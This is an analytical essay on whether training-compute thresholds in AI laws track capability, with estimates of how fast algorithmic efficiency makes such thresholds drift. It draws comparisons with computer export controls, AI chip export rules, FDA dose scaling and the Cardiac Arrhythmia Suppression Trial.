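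Most measurements of how capability varies with compute combine models from several years. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI finds that scores rise by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. The research group METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. Using this measure, the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* finds that ten times the compute goes with tasks about five times as long.

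Figures like these cannot show how much of the gain comes from compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that compute and METR's measure both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Anything else that improved steadily over those years would fit the data equally well. Cartwright describes the same difficulty in economics, where price affects both supply and demand, which never operate separately, so market data alone cannot reveal either one. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmark correlations rise when a sample covers a long period.

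Comparing models released at about the same time removes most of this problem, but no published study seems to report the correlation between compute and capability for such a group. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the nearest figure, a rank correlation of 0.489 between Epoch's compute estimates and how often models make the mistakes that a theory of human reasoning predicts. That figure concerns a kind of error rather than overall capability, and the models had different release dates.

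Epoch's GPQA results allow a rough calculation. The table shows nine of the models Epoch lists, all released between April and July 2024.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 4.3 × 10^23 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek | 1.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
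| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | 1.2 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

Across these nine models, the correlation between the logarithm of compute and the score is 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.92. Without Llama 3.1 405B, it falls to 0.40. A straight line fitted to all nine rises by about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 12 in Epoch's full data. With so few models, the difference in slope could be chance, but one would also expect it if better methods account for part of the trend across years.

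Comparing models in pairs is more informative than the correlation. When one model used more than three times the compute of the other, it scored higher in 21 of 25 pairs. When the two were within a factor of three, the one with more compute scored higher in 5 of 10 pairs, no better than chance.

All four widely separated pairs in which the model trained with less compute scored higher involve DeepSeek's models, which use only a small part of their network for each fragment of text. By 2024, models no longer all shared the same recipe, and that was enough to put a model trained with 10^24 FLOP ahead of one trained with about ten times as much. Four of the seven models below the European threshold also beat GLM-4, which is above it. However, GLM-4's compute is uncertain by a factor of ten either way because Epoch had to guess the model's size. Each score also has a sampling error of about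 1.5 to 4 points.

The exercise would be hard to repeat with today's leading models because their training compute is not public. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) could use release dates as an input because those are public. Epoch AI likewise says that it has much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones. There is therefore the least evidence about the models that the thresholds are meant to catch.

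### The largest budgets

Epoch still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear where spending on compute is highest, so it considers compute useful for choosing which models to examine. In the sample from 2024, the model with by far the most compute also had the best score. Zhang and colleagues found that the attainable score rises consistently with pre-training compute after post-training, though larger models often score below smaller ones before that stage. In mathematics, the newest models they tested raised the attainable score mainly at the high-compute end. Epoch's data on closed models with known compute gave a similar curve for GPQA.

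Compute also still matters within the new recipe. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates from programming and mathematics contests that each tenfold increase was worth about one standard deviation of human skill, with large error bars. Epoch expected the slowdown in training run growth to be temporary, because developers could not keep expanding reasoning training so quickly without increasing their total budget. In September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

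Capability seems to track a developer's total compute more closely than the compute used in any single run. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The extra compute went partly into experiments, through which OpenAI learned to train a better model with less compute. Experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, which relied on media reports. Compute thresholds apply to individual models, so they do not cover most of this spending.

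## How long does a fixed compute threshold stay informative?

A fixed number of training operations yields a more capable model each year, because developers keep finding better methods and data. The same number also falls further behind the largest training runs, because developers keep buying more chips. Which change matters more depends on what the legislature wants the threshold to do.

A legislature may want to cover every model that can do some dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. These models remain dangerous when better ones appear, so the law has to cover the hundredth model with the ability as well as the first. It may instead want to cover the leading models of the day, because nobody has yet had time to find out what they can do. California's act suggests both aims. It calls the models it covers "frontier models", but its duties concern catastrophic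 risk, which doesn't disappear when a model is no longer at the frontier.

### The lifetime of a threshold

Suppose that an ability takes C0 operations of training compute when a law passes, and that better methods cut this amount g-fold every year. After t years the ability takes

C(t) = C0 / g^t

A threshold fixed at C0 is then too high by a factor of g^t. Setting that factor equal to k and solving for t gives

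t = ln k / ln g

If g is 3, then after 2.303 / 1.099 = 2.1 years, or 25 months, a developer needs only a tenth of the compute that triggers the law to build a model with the ability.

A legislature can gain time by setting a lower threshold at the start. A threshold at a tenth of C0 would cover typical models with the ability for the first 25 months. A threshold at a hundredth of C0 would last only twice as long, because the time gained grows with the logarithm of the reduction, and it would cover many more harmless models from the first day.

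### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers call the quantity behind g algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training an image classifier to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, and at that rate a fixed threshold would be ten times too high after 53 months.

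The standard figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the test loss, size, training data and date of about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law that treats each year's better methods as equivalent to a larger network and more data. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A threshold becomes ten times too high after 3.3 halvings, so it lasts 27 months, or between 17 and 47 months across the confidence interval. Later writers usually round the rate to threefold a year, which gives the 25 months above.

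That study covers pre-training only and measures loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked from test scores instead, combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = s × ln(compute) + q

where s is how much capability extra compute adds and q is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To estimate s they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta trained models of different sizes with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore have kept capability constant while cutting ln(compute) by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 each year, and e^1.77 is about 6. At sixfold a year, a threshold is ten times too high after 15 months.

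The weak point is s, the capability gained from added compute. If compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the progress, so a small s implies a large g. The first two Llama generations gave estimates for g of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range for g runs from 1, which means methods don't improve, to 50. A threshold would last 7 months if g were 50 and indefinitely if g were 1.

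The fastest estimates come from a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the paper lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had needed. It then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Across scores from 5 to 60, the median fall was 16-fold a year, and a mean that gave more weight to scores with more data was about 60-fold. A threshold would last 10 months at the median rate and 7 months at the mean rate.

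Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated progress shared across the field from advantages specific to one company. Across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the study's first and last periods are 19 or 20 months apart, so this is roughly a 3.5-fold reduction per year.

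| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Months until a threshold is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 53 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 25 |
| Mertens and colleagues | One knowledge test, shared progress only | 3.5-fold | 22 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 15 (7 to never) |
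| MIRI, median | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 7 |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they count different models. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run, while the MIRI estimate includes them. An estimate used for a law aimed at a dangerous ability should include them, because the ability is just as dangerous if a developer copied it cheaply from someone else's model. The regulator needs the catch-up rate, meaning how quickly a later developer can match an existing model by any route.

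Mertens and colleagues show how far that rate can exceed shared progress. Among ten major developers, the smallest amount of compute used to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold over the period their data covers. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The model that used the least compute at each date reflects its developer's own techniques and, probably, some luck, as well as shared progress.

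Catch-up rates can also mislead, because they depend on how efficiently the first model in a series used compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the forum version of the MIRI work, reports rates for individual scores that range from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The highest comes from a series that starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and reached the same band of scores with far less compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its level of ability, not because someone found a tenfold better method that week, so the series starts too high and overstates the rate of progress.

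A critic in the comments took the spread as evidence that the method is unreliable, and suspected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were driving the result. The author reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16-fold while the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. When asked for a forecast, the critic expected the compute needed for a tested level of performance to fall about 13-fold within a year, which would keep a threshold informative for about 11 months.

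The series that starts with GPT-4 may be the most informative, because it is long and began at the real frontier. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index in March 2023 and was probably the first model above 20. Over the next 28 months, the compute needed to pass 20 fell about 8.6-fold a year, which gives a lifetime of 13 months. That rate is probably still somewhat too high, since developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data.

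The fastest rates also look doubtful over a longer period. President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and the New York and Illinois acts will apply the same number from January 2027, 38 months later. An ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 3 × 10^24 in January 2027 if the compute required fell threefold a year, and about 3 × 10^23 if it fell sixfold. At 60-fold it would take about 2 × 10^20, roughly a week's work for the single A100 processor in Heim and Koessler's calculation. That is implausible, so the highest rates probably apply only to the first months after an ability appears.

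#### Does the rate depend on scale?

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment that casts doubt on this. Researchers trained an older kind of network and a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, at several sizes. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. That figure deserves little trust because the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude, but the advantage did grow with size within the tested range. A threshold at 10^26 could therefore lose accuracy at a different speed from one at 10^23, and no published estimate is based on tests at the larger size.

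The same article notes that tenfold progress a year would imply a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 study, thinks better training data explains much of the gain. The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower. The author's best guess is still tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model at the threshold would fall tenfold in 12 months, with a range of 7 to 40 months.

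Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that published estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude.

#### Models that are already far from the average

Any value of g describes the average model. After allowing for date, developer and amount of compute, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. At 3.5-fold a year, average efficiency takes about three years to improve that much. So whatever the value of g, some models below the threshold will do as well as models far above it, even on the day a law takes effect.

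### The leading models

If a law targets the leading models, how long its fixed compute threshold stays informative depends on how fast the largest training runs grow. Their compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, which is about 4.5-fold a year. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a lower figure of 3.5-fold a year, but it fits a line to only twelve models, and leaving out BERT-Large raises the slope.

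The lifetime formula also works here, with the growth of the largest runs in place of g. If a law sets its threshold at the size of today's largest run, the largest run will be ten times the threshold after 17 months if runs grow fivefold a year, or after 22 months if they grow 3.5-fold. These estimates agree much better than those for efficiency, partly because counting operations is easier than comparing abilities.

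Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how this growth will change the number of models a law covers. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and estimated the share used to train models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

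| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within tenfold of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for the cumulative number of models at the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. When they published in April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. These counts almost exactly match a straight line between their figures for the ends of 2024 and 2025, though four months is a short test. The forecasts are probably too low, because the underlying database includes only notable models. However, the EU will not regulate models that developers never offer there.

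It is fairer to compare the last column with new models only. The median forecasts imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, while the number with compute close to the largest run stays near 15. A European office that used this threshold to find the leading models would spend a growing share of its time on models well behind them.

### Too wide and too narrow at once

A single threshold can err in both directions. Suppose a legislature sets it at 10^26 FLOP when the largest training run uses that much compute and some dangerous ability requires the same amount. Suppose also that the compute required for the ability then falls threefold each year, a cautious estimate, while the largest run grows fivefold each year.

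| Years after the law passes | Compute the ability takes (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

After two years, the law misses models that have the ability but used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. It also covers models that used a twenty-fifth of the leaders' compute. The legislature would have to lower the threshold ninefold to keep covering models with the ability, or raise it about 25-fold to keep covering only the leaders. The ratio between these two thresholds grows 15-fold every year, so no compromise works for long.

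Experts recommend moving thresholds in opposite directions. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, while Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that thresholds will have to fall. Barnett is writing about an international ban on training dangerous models, which would fail if a developer could train one below the threshold. If efficiency kept improving until a single consumer graphics card could train such a model, he thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible. Kumar and Manning say the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A legislature can't tell whether its threshold has become too high or too low until it decides which of these risks it is worried about.

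### Could a law follow a schedule?

Since the drift has a known direction, a legislature could write it into the law, for example by cutting the threshold to a third of its value every year. The EU Act lets the Commission update the threshold but, as Ansari points out, contains no formula for doing so automatically.

Lowering a threshold on a schedule can keep it more accurate than leaving it fixed, even if the schedule gets the rate of progress wrong. If the law lowers the threshold r-fold a year while the compute needed for the ability falls g-fold, the threshold is off by a factor of (g/r)^t after t years. With r = 3 and g = 6, it is four times too high after two years, while a fixed threshold would be 36 times too high. With g = 16, it is 28 times too high instead of 256 times. If progress is slower than the schedule, with g = 2, the threshold is too low by a factor of about two, while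 a fixed one would be four times too high. In proportional terms, the scheduled threshold is closer whenever g is greater than the square root of r, which is 1.73 for r = 3. Nearly all the central estimates of g for language models are well above that.

The schedule would have drawbacks. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that started to fall threefold a year at the end of 2025 would reach about 10^25 two years later and, on Kumar and Manning's medians, cover 117 models instead of 47. After a little over four years it would reach 10^24, an amount of compute that cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The law would then start to cover small firms and universities that a compute threshold is supposed to spare.

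Progress is also uneven. In the experiment that Epoch AI describes, most of the gain over the older network came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between network size and training data. An average over ten years may therefore be a poor guide to the next two. Tadepalli adds a reason to expect the rate to change, which is that AI systems now do part of the research that makes training more efficient. In a model of this feedback, with chips and human researchers held constant, progress accelerated without limit in 49% of simulations. The speed of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty. A schedule for updating the threshold based on past rates could be much too slow if progress accelerates in this way, or too fast if the feedback is weak and good ideas become harder to find.

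A schedule that raises the threshold to keep pace with the leading models would have failed recently, even though estimates of compute growth are close together. Suppose a law in March 2023 had set its threshold at a tenth of GPT-4's compute and raised it 4.2-fold a year, a widely cited growth rate. By September 2025 the threshold would have been 3.6 times GPT-4's compute. Most of the leading models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute, so the law would have missed them.

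A threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date would have done better, because it moves only when somebody trains a larger model. GPT-4.5's run, about ten times larger than GPT-4's, would have raised the threshold to about the level of GPT-4. Someone would still need to know the size of the largest run, which is no longer public.

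## How have other regulations fared with regularities that are not laws?

In 1991, about thirty years before any legislature set a fixed limit for AI models, the US Commerce Department began using a computer's rated speed to decide which exports needed a license. Computers improved so quickly that it soon had to raise the limit repeatedly. Medical regulators also rely on regularities that have exceptions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a formula for converting a safe dose in animals into a first dose for people. It has also approved drugs because they improved a measurement that usually correlates with survival. Of the three, the dosing formula has held up best, mainly because the FDA left a wide margin for error and used the formula to decide very little.

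### Computers rated by speed

The Commerce Department's unit of computer speed was the MTOPS, one million theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated a machine's rating from its design, so, like training compute, it could be known without testing the finished product. Officials used the rating as a proxy for military usefulness because faster machines could run larger simulations of nuclear explosions or aircraft.

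Most of the limits below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006). The later limits applied to countries such as Russia and China.

| Date | Rating above which an export needed a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
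| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

*Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counts seven revisions to the export limit between 1993 and 2002. Together they raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, an average of one doubling every ten months. By 2004 new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer.

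#### What the rating left out

In the early 1990s, nearly all high-performance computers were stand-alone machines, and the rating suited them reasonably well, though its users knew it was only a rough guide. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explained that a higher rating meant more raw speed but didn't show how well a machine would run a particular program. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments added that when a machine with a given rating had solved a problem, some machines with higher ratings might be unable to solve it, and some with lower ratings might succeed.

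As early as 1995, a Stanford study for the same two departments concluded that new technology had made MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. Officials, industry representatives and academics met in December 1997 and found that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of 2. They still considered the measure effective for single processors, but recommended that the government re-examine any such measure every two years.

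Clustering then undermined the limit, because a buyer could link many ordinary computers, none of which needed a license, into one system. In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. In August 2000 the President set the new limit at 28,000. That December, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the controls were ineffective and reported that government and industry experts agreed MTOPS was "outdated and invalid". The rating depended mostly on clock speed and ignored how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory. The rule also applied to one machine at a time, while buyers cared about total computing power.

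Officials disagreed about how much clustering mattered. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated that clusters reached at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters are little help with problems that can't be split into parts that run at the same time. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster didn't match a stand-alone machine, but the State Department thought clustering had made effective control impossible. Both positions imply that the rating was a poor guide to what a buyer could do.

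#### A limit that followed the market

The government chose its limits mainly by forecasting which machines would soon be on sale everywhere. It set the limit of 28,000 because it expected machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. The limit was 8% above that rating, but the ratings could be wrong by a factor of 2.

The law also required the President to assess the military uses of the machines that each change would release from control. The 1998 study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers rated up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's report in August 2000 covered only 22 applications. For the 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the administration relied on the computer industry's forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted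 the ten companies the administration had named as makers of such servers, and only one was producing them.

Raising a limit to match the market makes sense if the aim is to stop controlling what buyers can get anyway. It does little to keep a dangerous capability from anyone, since a simulation that ran on a 20,000-MTOPS machine in 1998 still ran on one in 2002. In 2006 the Defense Department defended the latest change by arguing that computers last only three to six years and that many exported ones would become obsolete. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) answered that a machine the United States no longer finds useful may still have military value for another country. Legislators who set a compute threshold for AI must likewise choose between following the leading models and covering every model with a dangerous ability.

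#### The replacement

In 2004 the Commerce Department convened the expert panel that GAO had recommended, and the panel agreed to replace MTOPS. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security put the new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, into effect with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau explained that the old formula counted short, low-precision operations, which cheap processors had come to perform very quickly. The formula therefore overstated these processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of 2.

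The new formula counts only high-precision (64-bit) operations and weights them by the kind of processor. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, get a weight of 0.9, and others get 0.3. The weights very roughly reflect how the two kinds had compared across a range of applications. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector machine needed a license above a peak of 0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other machine above 0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 trillion.

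The bureau had rejected simpler measures, such as a count of processors, and more elaborate ones that included memory speed, because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Its choice made the measure stronger, in Mitchell's sense, and easier to calculate, but didn't make the limit last longer. The government raised the new limit too, with reports to Congress in February 2011 and June 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. GAO found no record of why officials had picked 0.75 for the 2006 limit over the other values they considered. After the change, 28 of 29 recently licensed computers no longer needed a license.

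### AI chips designed to fit the limit

The drift in the MTOPS limit came mostly from ordinary technical progress. The chip controls of 2022 are a much clearer case of a company responding to the limit itself. In October of that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales to China of chips used for training advanced AI. The rule covered a chip only if it passed two limits, one on computing performance and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips, which ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second. The second limit made technical sense because developers spread a training run over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results.

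Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed chips with slower connections for the Chinese market. They were legal, but American officials believed they could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The limits treated slow connections as a sign that a chip was poorly suited to training. That sign became much less reliable once Nvidia chose the connection speed to satisfy the rule.

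In October 2023, a year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed as a criterion. The new rule restricts chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. It also restricts chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Performance density is the chip's performance divided by its area in square millimeters. A Bureau summary describes this measure as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

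The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the workaround as using many small chips in place of one restricted chip. Suppose a chip has a performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimeters, so its density is 6. If a designer cuts it into three chips, each has a performance of 1,600 and a density of 6, so the rule still covers them. Four chips with a performance of 1,200 each would fall outside the rule, but the designer now has to connect more and smaller chips, which makes the system slower and more expensive.

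The bureau also added a second, lower band of restricted chips and required sellers to notify it before exporting certain chips just under the main limit. The notifications gave officials information about the range a designer would target to avoid the rule. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau as saying it widened the scope because chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

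The bureau found the problem quickly because Nvidia sold the new chips openly and published their specifications. But a developer that stays under a compute threshold by using better training methods doesn't have to publish anything.

### From animal doses to human doses

A company about to test a new drug on people for the first time knows how animals reacted to it but not how people will. Researchers find the highest dose that caused no harmful effects in each animal species and convert it into a human dose. Converting by weight alone would be dangerous. Small animals use energy faster for their size and usually clear drugs faster, so a dose per kilogram that a mouse tolerates may poison a person.

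The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials*, issued in July 2005, recommends conversion by body surface area. In general form,

human dose = animal dose × (animal weight / human weight)^(1 − b)

where the doses are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight and b is a scaling exponent. Conversion by surface area corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67, because the surface of a body grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its weight. The company then picks the most appropriate species, by default the one that gives the lowest human dose, and divides by a safety factor, normally 10. Finally, it checks the result against the dose at which the drug is expected to start working.

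#### A disputed exponent

The exponent comes from research on metabolism, where its value has long been disputed. In 1883 the physiologist Max Rubner found that the heat dogs produced was proportional to their surface area, which implies an exponent of two-thirds. In 1932 the biologist Max Kleiber compared species of very different sizes and got a figure close to three-quarters. Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived three-quarters in 1997 from the geometry of the branching vessels that supply the body. Craig White and Roger Seymour reanalyzed data on mammals in 2003, correcting for body temperature, and got two-thirds again. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the relation for mammals curves even on logarithmic scales, so no single exponent fits it exactly.

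Kowalenko's candidates for a law of biology included an equation relating metabolic rate to mass and temperature. Biologists dispute its exponent, even though it is a favorite example of a biological law, but regulators didn't have to wait for them to agree. The table shows the human dose, for a 60-kilogram person, that corresponds to a safe animal dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram.

| Animal | Weight (kg) | Human dose if b = 0.67 (mg/kg) | Human dose if b = 0.75 (mg/kg) | Ratio |
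|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.02 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Rat | 0.15 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Dog | 10 | 27.7 | 31.9 | 1.2 |

The two disputed exponents give human doses that differ by less than a factor of 2, even when scaling from mice, while the safety factor is 10. The FDA's choice is also the cautious one, because the lower exponent gives the lower dose. If the true exponent were three-quarters, volunteers in the first trial would start with a lower dose than necessary, and the researchers could then raise it step by step while watching for side effects.

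The FDA (2005) notice that announced the guidance limits the method to the starting dose in trials with healthy adult volunteers. The method does not cover how fast to raise the dose, which depends on how the volunteers respond. It also has exceptions, such as large proteins given into the bloodstream, for which researchers convert doses by body weight. Slides by the toxicologist Jacobson-Kram emphasize that companies may use other methods if they justify them.

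#### When the animal was the wrong guide

The worst failure of animal-based dosing in this period came in March 2006, when researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram. Converting by surface area gave a human dose of about 16, which the safety factor of 10 reduced to 1.6. The company chose 0.1, sixteen times lower still. Within hours all six men had a violent immune reaction and organ failure, though they survived. The exponent had nothing to do with the failure.

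Later research traced the difference to certain human immune cells, which carry the molecule that the antibody binds to. The same kind of cell in the monkeys does not carry it, so no conversion between body sizes could have predicted the reaction. Steel's method, which compares two cases at the stages where they are most likely to differ, would have directed attention to those cells. The safety factor allowed for errors in the size of an effect but not for a mistake about whether the effect existed.

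In 2007 the European Medicines Agency told companies to take more care with drugs of this kind. For high-risk products it recommended a starting dose based on the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, which researchers estimate partly by using human cells. The accident led regulators to narrow their use of the surface-area method, but they kept it for ordinary drugs, and the FDA still listed its 2005 guidance as final in August 2026.

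### Heartbeats and deaths

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in a drug trial in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. Like training compute, it is a regulatory proxy. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent premature heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed those beats, and the FDA approved two of them, flecainide and encainide, largely on that evidence. Many doctors prescribed them because they believed that fewer premature beats meant fewer deaths.

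The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested this belief. The researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first gave each patient a drug, and only patients whose premature beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial. There, the researchers randomly assigned them to continue on the drug that had worked or to take a placebo. This design favored the drugs, because it excluded patients whose premature beats the drugs hadn't sufficiently reduced. The researchers were so confident in the drugs that they at first planned to test only for a benefit.

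They stopped the flecainide and encainide groups in April 1989, after an average of ten months. The final report, published in 1991, gives these deaths:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

In the drug group 8.3% of patients died, compared with 3.5% in the placebo group. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled deaths from irregular heartbeat, which they were supposed to prevent. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial, but a later phase showed that it was also harmful. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients taking it died, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

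The extra beats did predict death, but largely because a damaged heart causes both, the same common-cause pattern as in Woodward's barometer example. Suppressing the beats did not repair the damage, and the drugs could also kill by disturbing the heart's electrical activity. The FDA restricted flecainide and encainide to patients with life-threatening irregular heartbeats, and encainide's maker withdrew it from the American market in 1991.

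#### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. A trial that finds no effect on the surrogate should justify the conclusion that the drug has no effect on the true outcome, and vice versa. He gave conditions for checking this, which researchers usually list as four:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true outcome.
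- The surrogate is related to the true outcome.
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome.

If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the last condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

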